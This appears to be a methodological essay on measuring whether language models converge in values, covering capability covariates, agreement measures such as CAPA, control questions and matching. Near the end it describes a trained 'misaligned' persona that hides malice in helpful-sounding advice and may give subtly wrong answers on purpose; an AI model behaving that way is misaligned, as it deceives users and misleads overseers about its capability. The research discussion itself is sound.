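Similarity belongs to a pair of models, but a benchmark score belongs to one. The analyst therefore needs a rule for *pair capability*, and the usual options treat an uneven pair very differently:

| Scores of the two models | Lower score | Mean | Square root of the product | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 90 and 50 | 50 | 70 | 67 | 40 |
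| 70 and 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Using the **lower score** assumes that the weaker model limits how much the two can agree. This makes sense if two models can agree only when both understand the question. It also means that improving the stronger model doesn't change the pair's capability score.

With the **mean**, an extra point of capability raises the predicted similarity by the same amount whichever model gains it, so a strong model can make up for a weak one.

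Using the **product** means assuming that improving one model matters more when the other is already good. Noise has this kind of effect, because it multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In the earlier example, reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.9 reduced a true correlation of 0.8 to 0.48. Replacing the square root with the lower reliability would give 0.32, and replacing it with the mean would give 0.52. But a benchmark score isn't a reliability, and the product is badly misleading if the analyst has standardised the scores, because two models that are both two standard deviations below average get a product of +4, the same as two models that are both two standard deviations above it.

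Using the **absolute gap** assumes that models of similar capability have similar values, however capable they are. It is worth considering because Wang and colleagues found that, on occupational tasks, weak models resembled other weak models and strong models resembled other strong ones. The gap can't replace a measure of capability level, though, because two weak models can have the same gap as two strong ones.

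These rules overlap more than they seem to, because

lower score = mean − ½ × absolute gap

Choosing the lower score therefore fixes in advance how much the gap matters relative to the mean. An analyst who includes both the mean and the gap can learn this from the data, but must estimate one more quantity. Including the lower score as well would add no information.

Using the lower score also gives weak models a lot of influence. With 14 models and no tied scores, the weakest model's score becomes the pair capability for 13 of the 91 pairs, and the strongest model's score is never used. The seven weakest models determine the value for 70 of the pairs. A trend based on this rule mostly describes what happens as weak models improve, which may not help someone worried about frontier models.

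### Three similarity measures, one capability scale

*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) used the lower score in each of 91 pairs formed from 14 models. It compared the models' internal states, not their values, but it shows how much a result can depend on the choice of similarity measure.

For each model, they trained small additions that each push it into one of 75 behaviours, such as answering in French or adopting a persona. Each addition is a fixed set of numbers that shifts the model's internal state by the same amount for every input. They then tested whether behaviours that are close together in one model are also close together in another. Their capability covariate was how well each model predicted text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

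They compared the arrangements with three measures, and correlated each with pair capability:

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with pair capability | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | The rank order of the angles between behaviours | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| Mutual-kNN | Which behaviours are nearest neighbours | 0.40 | 0.033 |
| CKA | The overall geometry, ignoring rotation and scale | −0.38 | 0.93 |

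The RSA result alone suggests that models become much more alike as they become more capable, but the CKA result shows no sign of this. The CKA p-value of 0.93 comes from a one-sided test for whether similarity rises with capability, so it means that about 93% of random shuffles gave a correlation at least as high as −0.38. A one-sided test for a fall would have given a p-value of about 0.07, so the data don't establish a decline under CKA either. Dividing the usual 0.05 threshold by three, to allow for the three measures, gives 0.017. Only the RSA result meets that stricter threshold, so the mutual-kNN result is fragile.

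The RSA correlation stayed at 0.68 when Gröger, Wen and Brbić measured text prediction per byte instead of per token, so the way models split text doesn't explain the correlation. However, they kept the same pair rule and type of covariate, and using an exam score with the mean as the pair rule could give a different result.

### Too many covariates for the number of models

Since every covariate has flaws, it's tempting to include them all. With a small fleet, this makes almost any result look good.

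Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models six moral dilemmas and had a language model classify the reasoning in each reply by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment (stage 1) to universal principles (stage 6). In one analysis, they tried to predict each model's average stage from eight measures they call capability predictors. These are features of the text, such as response length and sentence count, rather than test scores.

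The eight predictors explained 84% of the variance between models (an R² of 0.84), which sounds impressive. But eight columns of random numbers would explain 8/12 of the variance among 13 models on average, or 67%. The adjusted R² allows for this:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − k − 1)

With n = 13 models and k = 8 predictors, the adjusted R² is 1 − 0.16 × 12/4, or 0.52. That figure is very uncertain, because only four degrees of freedom remain to estimate the error. The p-value for the whole regression was 0.18, so the data are compatible with the predictors having no effect. Kasat and colleagues conclude that none of the eight reliably predicts moral stage.

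The individual coefficients were no more informative. Response length and sentence count correlated at 0.93, so they measure nearly the same thing. Yet sentence count had the largest positive coefficient and response length had the most negative one. Benchmark scores would have the same problem, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

Elsewhere in the paper, Kasat and colleagues report that a regression on all their extracted measures explained 68% of the variance, compared with 27% for model size alone. They don't reconcile the 68% with the 84%. If the regression used the same eight predictors, replacing them with random numbers would explain almost exactly as much of the variance.

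Working with pairs can hide how few models there are. A set of 14 models has 91 pairs, which looks like enough data for eight covariates, but it still has only 14 capability scores. With so few models, one covariate is realistic and two are hard to justify. Combining benchmarks into a single index before the analysis uses all of them without adding coefficients.

### Moral-reasoning skill

General capability may be the wrong measure for matching models. A model could be excellent at mathematics but poor at noticing who gets hurt in a dilemma, so matching models on how well they reason about moral questions might seem better.

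*MOREBENCH* (2025) measures moral reasoning. Experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, such as whether a model identifies the relevant considerations and explains how it weighs them. Another language model checks which criteria a model's reasoning meets. The study tested 14 reasoning models on half the scenarios and compared their results with four general measures: Chatbot Arena (which ranks models by users' preferences), Humanity's Last Exam, AIME 25 and LiveCodeBench (a programming test). The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216, and the study concludes that these measures can't predict moral reasoning.

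Fourteen models are too few to support that conclusion. With that many, a correlation has to be above about 0.53 or below about −0.53 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study with 14 models would detect it less than half the time. The 95% interval around the highest estimate, 0.216, runs from about −0.36 to 0.67. Detecting a true correlation of 0.3 with 80% power would take about 85 models. The 14 models also come from only five developers, so they provide less evidence than 14 independent models would.

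The scores also depend heavily on length, because a longer chain of reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion. Adjusting for length changes the apparent relationship between model size and moral reasoning. *MOREBENCH* compares five model families by size, and under its regular scoring, the largest model didn't come first in any of them. Under a second version that divides the score by length, the largest model came first in four.

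Scores also differ between developers, so matching models on this score could amount to matching them by developer. The two Qwen3 models met about 69% of the criteria for identifying relevant considerations, while the three Gemini models met 32% to 37%. Some of this gap may be due to how much reasoning the researchers could see, because companies with closed models tend to release summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text.

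The rubrics also contain value judgements, since they reflect what the experts thought a good answer should consider and penalise harmful or illegal advice. But they don't seem to favour particular verdicts. When experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, the two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. The score therefore depends less on values than one that rewards a particular moral answer, but two models that meet the same criteria still give weight to many of the same considerations.

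Better moral reasoning could also lead capable models to share values. Controlling for moral-reasoning skill would then remove the effect being studied, so the skill is better suited to a second analysis than to use as the main covariate. If the excess similarity in values disappears after matching models on this skill, the models may have converged because they reason alike, or the score may have measured their values a second time.

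### Fixing the choice in advance

An analyst who tries four covariates with three pair rules has 12 estimates of the excess to choose from. If the 12 tests were independent and there were no real excess, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 46%. The estimates overlap, so the actual chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

The analyst should therefore settle the following before calculating any similarity between value vectors:

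- the covariate, including its benchmarks, version, date, prompts and thinking mode
- the rule for pair capability
- what happens to models with missing scores
- the alternatives to report, whatever they show

The analyst can still use data to choose the capability measure, as long as those data don't reveal which models agree. The analyst can safely examine how widely scores vary across the models, how reliable the benchmark is, and how strongly its scores correlate with the consistency of each model's answers.

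A sensible default is to measure capability with one composite of non-moral benchmarks and give each pair of models the mean of its two scores, adding the absolute gap between them if there are enough models. Alternatives could include the Epoch Capabilities Index, MMLU without its moral subjects, and the lower of the two scores instead of the mean. Language-modelling loss can serve as a further check on the open-weight models. Where an alternative covers fewer models, the analyst should rerun the main analysis on the same subset, so that the effect of dropping models isn't mistaken for an effect of the covariate.

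The report should give the main estimate and the full range of estimates across the alternative capability measures. An excess of 0.10 that stays between 0.07 and 0.12 under every alternative doesn't depend much on how the analyst measured capability. If the range runs from −0.02 to 0.10, the analyst can't claim an excess without a good reason, written down beforehand, to trust one covariate over the others. It's also worth running the test with the full MMLU score and again without the moral subjects. If the excess is larger without them, matching on moral questions was probably removing some of the convergence from the estimate.

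## Predicting agreement from accuracy alone

For exam questions, simple arithmetic can turn two models' capability scores into a prediction of how alike they will be. If each model answers 90% of the questions correctly and they make their mistakes independently, they will both be right on 81%. Any agreement beyond what their accuracies imply needs another explanation. Researchers have used this baseline to show that capable models share more mistakes than their accuracy predicts, which sounds similar to the claim about values.

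### Error consistency

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) asked whether image classifiers recognise objects the way people do. They checked, picture by picture, whether two observers were both right or both wrong. Comparing accuracy wasn't enough, since two observers can both score 75% while failing on different pictures.

If the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and err independently, the expected share of matching results is

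c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong. *Error consistency* takes the observed share, c_obs, and divides its excess over chance by the largest excess possible:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

This is the formula for Cohen's kappa, but the chance level comes from accuracy instead of from how often each observer picks each option. A value of 0 means the errors look independent, and 1 means the observers fail on exactly the same pictures.

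One experiment used pictures of objects with the texture of something else. People had an average error consistency of 0.331 with one another but only 0.068 with ResNet-50, a standard neural network. ResNet-50 scored 0.711 with CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. The two networks failed on largely the same pictures, which were mostly not the ones people found hard.

Error consistency works poorly near perfect accuracy. Two models at 99% would make about three mistakes between them on 160 pictures, which is too few to compare. The maximum possible error consistency is also lower when the models' accuracies differ. A model at 90% and another at 50% can both be right or both be wrong on at most 60% of questions, and they would do so on 50% by chance, so their error consistency can't exceed 0.2.

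### From error consistency to CAPA

On a multiple-choice exam, two models can both be wrong and still choose different answers. Error consistency counts this as a match. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduced *chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement*, or CAPA, which counts a match only when the models choose the same option. It also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option:

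c_obs = the average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

The sum over the options o is the probability that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

For the chance level, let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer. CAPA assumes that independent models spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong answers. With m options per question,

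c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (m − 1)

CAPA is then (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), as before. For models that put all their probability on one option, p̄ is simply accuracy. With four options, the expected agreement is:

| Accuracies of the two models | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 81.3% |
| 90% and 50% | 46.7% |
| 70% and 70% | 52.0% |
| 50% and 50% | 33.3% |

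If two models with 90% accuracy agree on 88% of the questions, their CAPA is (0.88 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.36. Two models with 50% accuracy and the same agreement would have a CAPA of 0.82.

Because CAPA uses probabilities, it depends on confidence as well as on which mistakes the models share. If a model gives 70% to the right answer on every question and 10% to each of the other three, its CAPA with a copy of itself is 0, because answers drawn at random from the two copies' probabilities would agree 52% of the time, the same rate expected by chance. If the model instead put all its probability on one option per question and was right on 70% of the questions, its CAPA with a copy would be 1. Similarity could therefore appear to rise with capability just because more capable models are more confident. Goel and colleagues checked for this by counting only each model's top choice,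 and found much the same trend.

### Capable models share more mistakes

That trend comes from 130 models on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Goel and colleagues used the models' answers to 11,828 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and to 23 tasks from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. They roughly matched the models on capability by sorting them into five buckets by accuracy, then compared each model only with models in its bucket from other developers. Average CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks and in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects. A similarity score based on Jensen-Shannon divergence stayed flat as accuracy rose but varied widely, so the trend depends partly on the measure.

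The trend was steeper among models with instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. In a small comparison of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, pairs of untuned models from different families had a CAPA of 0.01 to 0.04, while their tuned versions had 0.06 to 0.17. Goel and colleagues suggest this is because developers tuned their models on similar data. Overconfidence may also contribute, since they found it in the tuned models but not in the untuned ones.

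*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Across 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, the average rate was 0.423. Picking among the wrong answers at random would have given 0.127, since most questions had ten options. Across 71 models on HELM, the Stanford leaderboard, the average was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for random picking among three wrong answers.

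Kim and colleagues then used regression to predict this agreement from accuracy, developer and, for the Hugging Face models, base architecture and other features such as size. For two models with different developers and architectures, and otherwise average features, their coefficients imply the following:

| Accuracy of the two models | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Both one standard deviation above average | 0.45 | 0.74 |
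| One above, one below | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Both one standard deviation below average | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Having the same developer added 0.07 on Hugging Face and 0.02 on HELM. Having the same architecture added 0.08 on Hugging Face; the HELM regression didn't include architecture. Accuracy mattered much more on HELM than on Hugging Face, where two weak models even agreed slightly more than a weak model and a strong one. This faintly resembles the pattern Wang and colleagues noticed in occupational preferences.

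The agreement between some pairs of models is hard to explain. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of the exam. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

The formula for chance agreement is exact only if its assumptions hold, and real exams break several of them.

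Some wrong answers are more tempting than others. On *ADAGE*, a test of analogies between proverbs, the most popular wrong answer to a question attracted more than half of the wrong responses, even in Amharic, where the models scored near chance. *ADAGE* (2026) compares this with the one-third expected from an even spread over three wrong answers, but the most popular answer gets more than a third by luck alone. If ten models choose among the wrong answers at random, the most popular one will get 49% of their responses on average, so the Amharic figure may mean very little.

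Answer labels can also create shared errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the mistakes of 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for particular answer letters, and the preference stayed with the letters when Ali rotated the options. This pattern depended on a single model, Llama-3.2-1B. Dropping each model in turn is an easy way to check whether one model is responsible for a result.

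**Uneven difficulty** has a larger effect. Suppose two models each get 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones right, on an exam with equal numbers of each. Both score 70%, so the formula predicts 52% agreement with four options. Even if their errors are independent within each half, they will agree on 60.3% of questions, which gives a CAPA of 0.17. That matches the highest figure in the comparison of small tuned models. Two models that guess on everything would have a CAPA of 0, because no question is easier for them than any other. Similarity can therefore rise with capability just because some questions become easy for better models.

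Goel and colleagues tried to rule this out. They grouped questions by how many models answered them correctly and found similar average CAPA at each level, with a slight increase for the hardest questions. But they averaged over all five capability buckets, so the check doesn't show whether the trend persists among questions of equal difficulty. Jo and colleagues let difficulty vary in their null model and found much less excess agreement.

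**Mistakes in the answer key** can produce a trend that looks even more like shared error. Suppose 5% of the questions on a four-option exam have the wrong answer marked as correct. Two strong models know the true answer to all of these and get 95% of the other questions right, making their mistakes independently. Both score 90%. Their CAPA is 0.50, and they give the same answer on 97% of the questions marked wrong for both, because on most of those both gave the true answer. Two weak models that know half the answers and otherwise guess would have a CAPA of only 0.04 and would give the same answer on 38% of the questions marked wrong for both.

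The HELM data come from MMLU, where Gema and colleagues found errors of this kind, so such errors could explain some of the steep HELM trend. The effect on Goel and colleagues' trend is probably smaller, since most models score well below 90% on MMLU-Pro. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the responses of a panel of models to score how likely each question is to be mislabelled. A person still has to check the suspect questions, because a misconception shared by all strong models produces the same pattern of responses as a wrong answer key.

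Equal values of these measures don't always mean equal similarity. Suppose each model has a hidden score on every question and answers correctly if the score passes a threshold. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses this kind of setup to show that the link between agreement and the correlation of hidden scores depends on accuracy. If two models' hidden scores correlate at 0.5, their error consistency is 0.33 when both have 50% accuracy, but 0.25 when both have 10% or 90%. On an exam with ten options per question, where guessing scores about 10%, some of the rise in measured similarity from weak to middling models could come from how the measure changes with accuracy. Between 50% and 90% accuracy, the same effect would partly hide a rise in underlying similarity.

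### Values have no answer key

An analyst can fix these problems, at least in principle, by rotating the options, modeling the difficulty of each question and correcting the answer key. Questions about values present a more basic obstacle, because the formula requires the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, and these questions have no correct answer. Two models that score 90% on every exam could agree on all of 100 moral dilemmas or on none of them.

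If a dilemma has two options and the analyst shuffles their order, two models with unrelated values should agree half the time, however capable they are. Capability still affects how consistently the models answer and how well they understand the question, but the analyst can't use exam accuracy to calculate how either would change the expected rate of agreement.

One way around this is to treat the most common answer as correct, but that can give absurd results. Suppose nine models hold exactly the same values, but each gives an answer that conflicts with those values on a random 10% of dilemmas. Each is 90% "accurate" when measured against the majority, so the formula predicts 82% agreement. They do agree on 82%, so their CAPA is 0 even though their values are identical.

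Nine models that answer every dilemma by flipping a coin would each agree with the majority 64% of the time, partly because each model's own vote counts towards the majority. The formula then predicts that any two of them will agree on 54% of dilemmas. They actually agree on 50%, which gives a CAPA of −0.08. The measure barely distinguishes a fleet with identical values from one with no values, for the same reason that subtracting a fleet's own average hides convergence.

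Using people's majority answer as the key avoids some of this, because a model's own vote no longer affects the key. CAPA then measures whether models agree more than their shared tendency to side with most people would predict. That is reasonable, but it assumes that siding with most people is a competence and not a value. If all the models had converged on the majority human view, the test would again show no excess agreement.

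Goel and colleagues recommend a change to CAPA for preference judgements that makes opposition easier to see, but the calculation still requires a keyed answer. Suppose one model picks the keyed answer 90% of the time, another picks it 10% of the time, and they disagree on every two-option question. Ordinary CAPA is −0.22. The adjusted version divides by the difference between chance agreement and the lowest possible agreement, which gives −1.

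### Control questions as a measured baseline

The alternative is to measure the baseline with value-free control questions like those described earlier. With the same layout, number of options and repetitions in both sets, the analyst computes for each pair

gap = agreement on value questions − agreement on control questions

Suppose weak pairs agree on 58% of the value questions and 60% of the controls, while strong pairs agree on 83% and 85%. Agreement on values is 25 points higher in the strong pairs, but the gap (agreement on values minus agreement on controls) is −2 points in both groups, so none of the increase is specific to values. If the strong pairs had agreed on only 70% of the controls, their gap would have been 13 points.

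The result depends heavily on the control questions. If the controls are factual, models that answer correctly will agree simply because they are right. Two models that are 98% accurate at comparing distances must agree on at least 96% of those questions, so their agreement on value questions can be at most four percentage points higher. Harder factual questions leave room for a larger gap. Another option is to use choices with no right answer and no moral content, such as the baby names that Blumer and colleagues used, though models may favor the same names too. Reporting the gap with both kinds of control would show how much it depends on which one is used.

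Models also have to answer the controls about as consistently as the value questions. Suppose two models have the same preferred answer to every question in both sets, but each gives that answer 95% of the time on the controls and 80% of the time on the value questions. They will agree on 90.5% of the controls and 68% of the value questions, a gap of −22.5 points even though their preferred answers are identical. Asking each model every question twice would reveal this, because each model would match its own earlier answers at the same two rates. The analyst can then keep only the controls that models answer about as consistently as the value questions.

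The baseline may also depend on subject matter. In *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) gave eight models the same exam in 20 languages and used CAPA to compare each model's answers across languages. The answers were more consistent in science and mathematics than in the humanities, even though CAPA adjusts for accuracy. If pairs of different models show the same pattern, control questions in mathematics will give a higher baseline than those in history. Letter preferences can also affect the baseline, because Ali found that part of their effect is on guesses. If models guess more often on the controls, a shared preference for "A" will raise agreement there more than on the value questions. Shuffling the options separately for each model prevents this, as it does for the value questions.

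If the controls are well matched, a positive gap means that format and general steadiness can't explain all of the agreement on values. The rest could arise because the models learned the same views from shared text, because their developers trained them towards similar norms, or because the value questions had more obvious answers.

The gap would be zero if models had converged equally on facts and values, but also if they had converged on neither. A negative gap doesn't mean that values have diverged, because factual questions have correct answers that capable models can converge on, and dilemmas may not.

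Giving both sets of questions to people would help separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the models. If people also agree 13 points more on the value questions than on the controls, the same gap in agreement among models probably reflects the choice of questions.

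## Matching models on benchmark scores

Matching needs no formula for turning scores into similarity. For each fleet model, the analyst finds a reference model with nearly the same benchmark score, then compares how alike the fleet models are with how alike their counterparts are. Medicine and economics use the same technique to compare people who received a treatment with similar people who didn't. The steps are:

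1. Define the fleet and the reference set. The fleet might be the flagship models of four rival companies, and the reference set might be models from developers with no obvious reason to arrive at the same values.
2. Choose a *caliper*, the largest gap in score that still counts as a match.
3. Match each fleet model to one or more reference models within the caliper.
4. Check that the two groups are balanced, meaning that their scores have a similar average and spread.
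5. Subtract the mean similarity within the matched reference set from the mean similarity within the fleet.

Models should be matched before the analyst looks at how similar their values are. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, advises researchers not to use outcomes, which here are the value similarities, when choosing matches, even if they already have the data. An analyst who hasn't seen the similarities can redo the matching until the groups are balanced on benchmark scores, without steering the result.

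### A worked example

Suppose the fleet is models A to D, the reference set is models P to S, and the caliper is 3 points on a composite of non-moral benchmarks.

| Fleet model | Score | Reference match | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | P | 82 | 2 |
| B | 80 | Q | 81 | 1 |
| C | 76 | R | 75 | 1 |
| D | 72 | S | 70 | 2 |

The fleet's average benchmark score is 78 and the reference set's is 77. Dividing that difference by the fleet's standard deviation of 5.2 gives a standardised difference of 0.19. The fleet's variance is 0.85 times the reference set's. Both values are within Stuart's limits, which are 0.25 for the standardised difference and 0.5 to 2 for the variance ratio. Beyond those limits, regression can't be trusted to remove the remaining imbalance.

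A significance test is the wrong way to check whether two groups of models have similar benchmark scores, because in a small sample even a large gap usually isn't significant. With four models in each group, a gap of a full standard deviation gives a p-value of about 0.2.

Each group of four has six pairs, and each fleet pair has a counterpart:

| Fleet pair | Similarity | Reference pair | Similarity | Difference |
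|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.84 | P and Q | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| A and C | 0.80 | P and R | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| A and D | 0.74 | P and S | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| B and C | 0.78 | Q and R | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| B and D | 0.72 | Q and S | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| C and D | 0.68 | R and S | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Mean | 0.76 | | 0.62 | 0.14 |

The excess similarity is 0.76 − 0.62, or 0.14. A permutation test can show whether chance could produce a gap that large. Part of the gap comes from the fleet's average score being one point higher. Among the reference pairs, similarity rises by about 0.024 for each point of average score, so adjusting for the difference leaves an excess of about 0.12.

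The caliper has a large effect in a sample this small. Medical studies usually match on a score that combines many variables, and a common caliper there is a quarter of a standard deviation. In this example that would be 1.3 points, which would leave only one matched pair, B and C. A wider caliper keeps more models but lets capability differ between the groups, which can bias the comparison. *Asymptotics of Caliper Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* shows that if the analyst accepts every match within the caliper, a larger sample removes this bias only if the caliper shrinks as the sample grows.

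### Neighbours, buckets and whole pairs

The example used one-to-one nearest-neighbour matching, in which each reference model can be matched only once. The results can depend on the order of matching. Suppose the fleet scores are 80 and 77, and the reference scores are 78 and 74. If the fleet model at 80 is matched first, it is paired with 78 and the model at 77 is paired with 74, so both have matches within 3 points. If the model at 77 is matched first, it is paired with 78, and the model at 80 has no match within 3 points. *Optimal matching* avoids this problem by choosing all the matches together to minimise the total gap.

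With a larger reference set, each fleet model can have several matches. The pair A and B is then compared with the average over pairs that take one model from A's matches and one from B's. This makes the baseline steadier, but the second and third matches are further away in score than the first. Mazeika and colleagues also grouped each model with its nearest neighbours on MMLU, but had no separate reference set to compare the groups with.

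**Buckets** are ranges of scores. The analyst computes the excess inside each bucket and averages the results. Stuart reports a finding from 1968 that five buckets remove at least 90% of the bias from a single variable, which is probably why five is so common. Five buckets are hard to fill with a small fleet, because each needs at least two fleet models and two reference models to contain a pair of each kind. That takes at least 20 models, and with exactly 20, each bucket has only one pair of each kind. Buckets also leave out every pair of a strong model and a weak one.

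In **whole-pair matching**, the analyst matches each fleet pair with a reference pair whose two scores are close to its own. For example, a fleet pair scoring 84 and 72 is matched with a reference pair scoring near 84 and 72. Two models that both score 78 have the same mean but would be a poor match, because a weak model may limit how similar an uneven pair can be. Matching pairs also lets the analyst reject particular combinations, such as two reference models from the same company, while keeping both models in the rest of the analysis.

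### When equal scores are not enough

Matching works worst at the frontier, where the question of shared values matters most. Few models outside the fleet score as high as the strongest models on the market, and those that do often come from the same companies. Stuart gives the example of a study in which all adolescents who use drugs heavily also drink heavily, so no analysis of the data can separate the effects of the two. Similarly, if every model above a certain score comes from the few developers whose convergence is in question, no analysis can separate the effect of capability from the effect of belonging to that group.

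The analyst can drop the fleet models that have no match, but the result then doesn't cover the strongest ones. Widening the caliper to find matches for them is worse. If a fleet model that scores 92 is matched to a model that scores 84, every pair that includes the fleet model has a mean score 4 points higher than its counterpart pair. At the rate in the worked example, this adds about 0.10 to the apparent excess of each of those pairs.

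**Wide buckets** cause the same error less visibly. In a bucket that runs from 70 to 90, the fleet models might average 85 and the reference models 75. Capability alone would then make similarity differ by 0.24, more than the 0.14 in the example. Checking balance inside each bucket, as well as across the whole sample, reveals the problem.

**Age and size** can differ even when scores are equal. A flagship from two years ago may have the same score as a small recent model, so a test on last generation's fleet will have plenty of matches, but many will be newer. Nakayashiki and Watanabe found that the excess overlap between two models' choices of important sentences was 5.6% for models from 2024 and 17.8% for those from 2026. Newer models are also more capable, so age may not explain the whole difference, and choosing sentences isn't a test of values. But if values follow a similar pattern,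 newer reference models will hide convergence in an older fleet, and older reference models will exaggerate it in a new one.

Models with the same benchmark scores can also differ in post-training. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared the value profiles of models before and after instruction tuning. On the study's scale, the shift was 0.16 and 0.18 for two Llama 2 models but 6.03 for Llama 3.1 8B. A reference set of lightly tuned models could therefore have much more varied values than a heavily tuned fleet with the same scores. However, the analyst shouldn't match on post-training if post-training is the suspected cause of convergence.

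If models must match on every characteristic, few will remain. Stuart describes a 1947 study in which 671 treated people and 523 controls yielded only 23 pairs that matched exactly on six variables. It's more practical to match models on score, then report how the groups differ in release date, size and type of post-training. The analyst should also compare the reliability of the groups' value vectors, because noisier vectors in the reference set would create a false excess of similarity.

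**Reusing matches** helps when suitable reference models are scarce, because several fleet models can share the closest one. In most fields this only makes uncertainty harder to calculate, but with pairs it can invalidate the comparison. If P is the match for both A and B, the counterpart of their pair is P with itself, which has a similarity of 1 and must be excluded. If P is the match for A, B and C, and S is the match for D, the only usable counterpart is P with S, so the baseline depends on a single similarity score.

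Even without reuse, each reference model in the example belongs to half of the pairs. If S had unusual values that made its similarity to each of the other three reference models 0.20 lower, the excess would rise from 0.14 to 0.24. A simple check is to remove each fleet model and its match in turn. In the example, the excess stays between 0.13 and 0.15, so the result doesn't depend on any single match.

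### Copies of one model with different values

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by post-training copies of one base model towards different values and keeping only those whose benchmark scores remain equal. The copies have the same size, age and pre-training text, so any difference in their values must come from post-training.

The closest match in capability comes from *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which compared only one pair of models. The researchers trained both identically, with the same random seeds, except for the *constitution*, a list of principles used in training to judge the model's answers. One constitution came from the company Anthropic and the other from suggestions by American adults. The models scored 72.4% and 72.3% on MMLU, and 85.2% and 85.6% on a test of school mathematics. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in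 all nine categories tested. But roughly half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, and the study found no significant difference in which American political groups the models resembled more.

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, offer many more. They trained three open-weight models towards 11 personas each and released the weights. Three of the personas concern values: "flourishing" puts humanity's good first, "loving" cares for all living things, and "misaligned" hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. Their MMLU scores show where a match is possible:

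| Base model | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 56.8 |

The flourishing and loving copies of each model are within 2.5 points of each other on all five benchmarks in the study. The misaligned copies are harder to match. Qwen's misaligned copy shows no obvious drop on MMLU, but it scored 52.7% on ARC Challenge, a science exam, while the original scored 59.0%. Maiya and colleagues suggest that this kind of drop may be deliberate, because the misaligned constitution encourages subtly wrong answers. If so, the score partly measures the model's values, and matching models on it would be a mistake.

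In the same study, the models became much more similar while their capability barely changed. Before training, the three base models' rankings of about 150 character traits correlated at 0.44 on average. After all three had the loving training, the average correlation was 0.87, while their average MMLU score had fallen by one point. Treating the loving copies as the fleet and the originals as their matches gives an excess similarity of 0.43.

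Some of that excess may come from steadier answers, since training also made the models' preferences stronger. Noise could explain all of it only if the original rankings had a reliability of about 0.5, which seems low for scores based on 25,000 judgements per model. A bigger worry is that GLM 4.5 Air both wrote the example replies used in training and judged which traits the trained models showed, so its own style may have influenced its judgements. The comparison also covers character traits, which may not predict which of two outcomes a model would choose.

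A fairer reference set would give each base model a different persona, such as a loving Llama, a flourishing Qwen and a poetic Gemma. Every model compared would then have had character training, but only the fleet's models would share a persona. Since the weights are public, a researcher could run this test with forced choices between outcomes.

Copies can also end up with different values when nobody intends it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same base models on two popular datasets, WildChat (real conversations with a chatbot) and Alpaca (machine-written tasks), and measured their stances on 11 topics. On immigration, WildChat raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, while Alpaca raised it by 1 point and made the model more supportive instead. The researchers report no loss of performance on standard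 benchmarks, including MMLU, but the copies' scores may still have differed, because one could have improved more than the other.

In a later experiment, they wrote a supporting and an opposing reply to each of 9,453 prompts and trained model copies to prefer one side or the other. This design is close to ideal because both copies train on the same text and only the labels differ. The result depended on the training algorithm. DPO, a common method, raised support for immigration by 53 points when the supporting replies were preferred. PPO, another common method, changed it by no more than 2 points in either direction.

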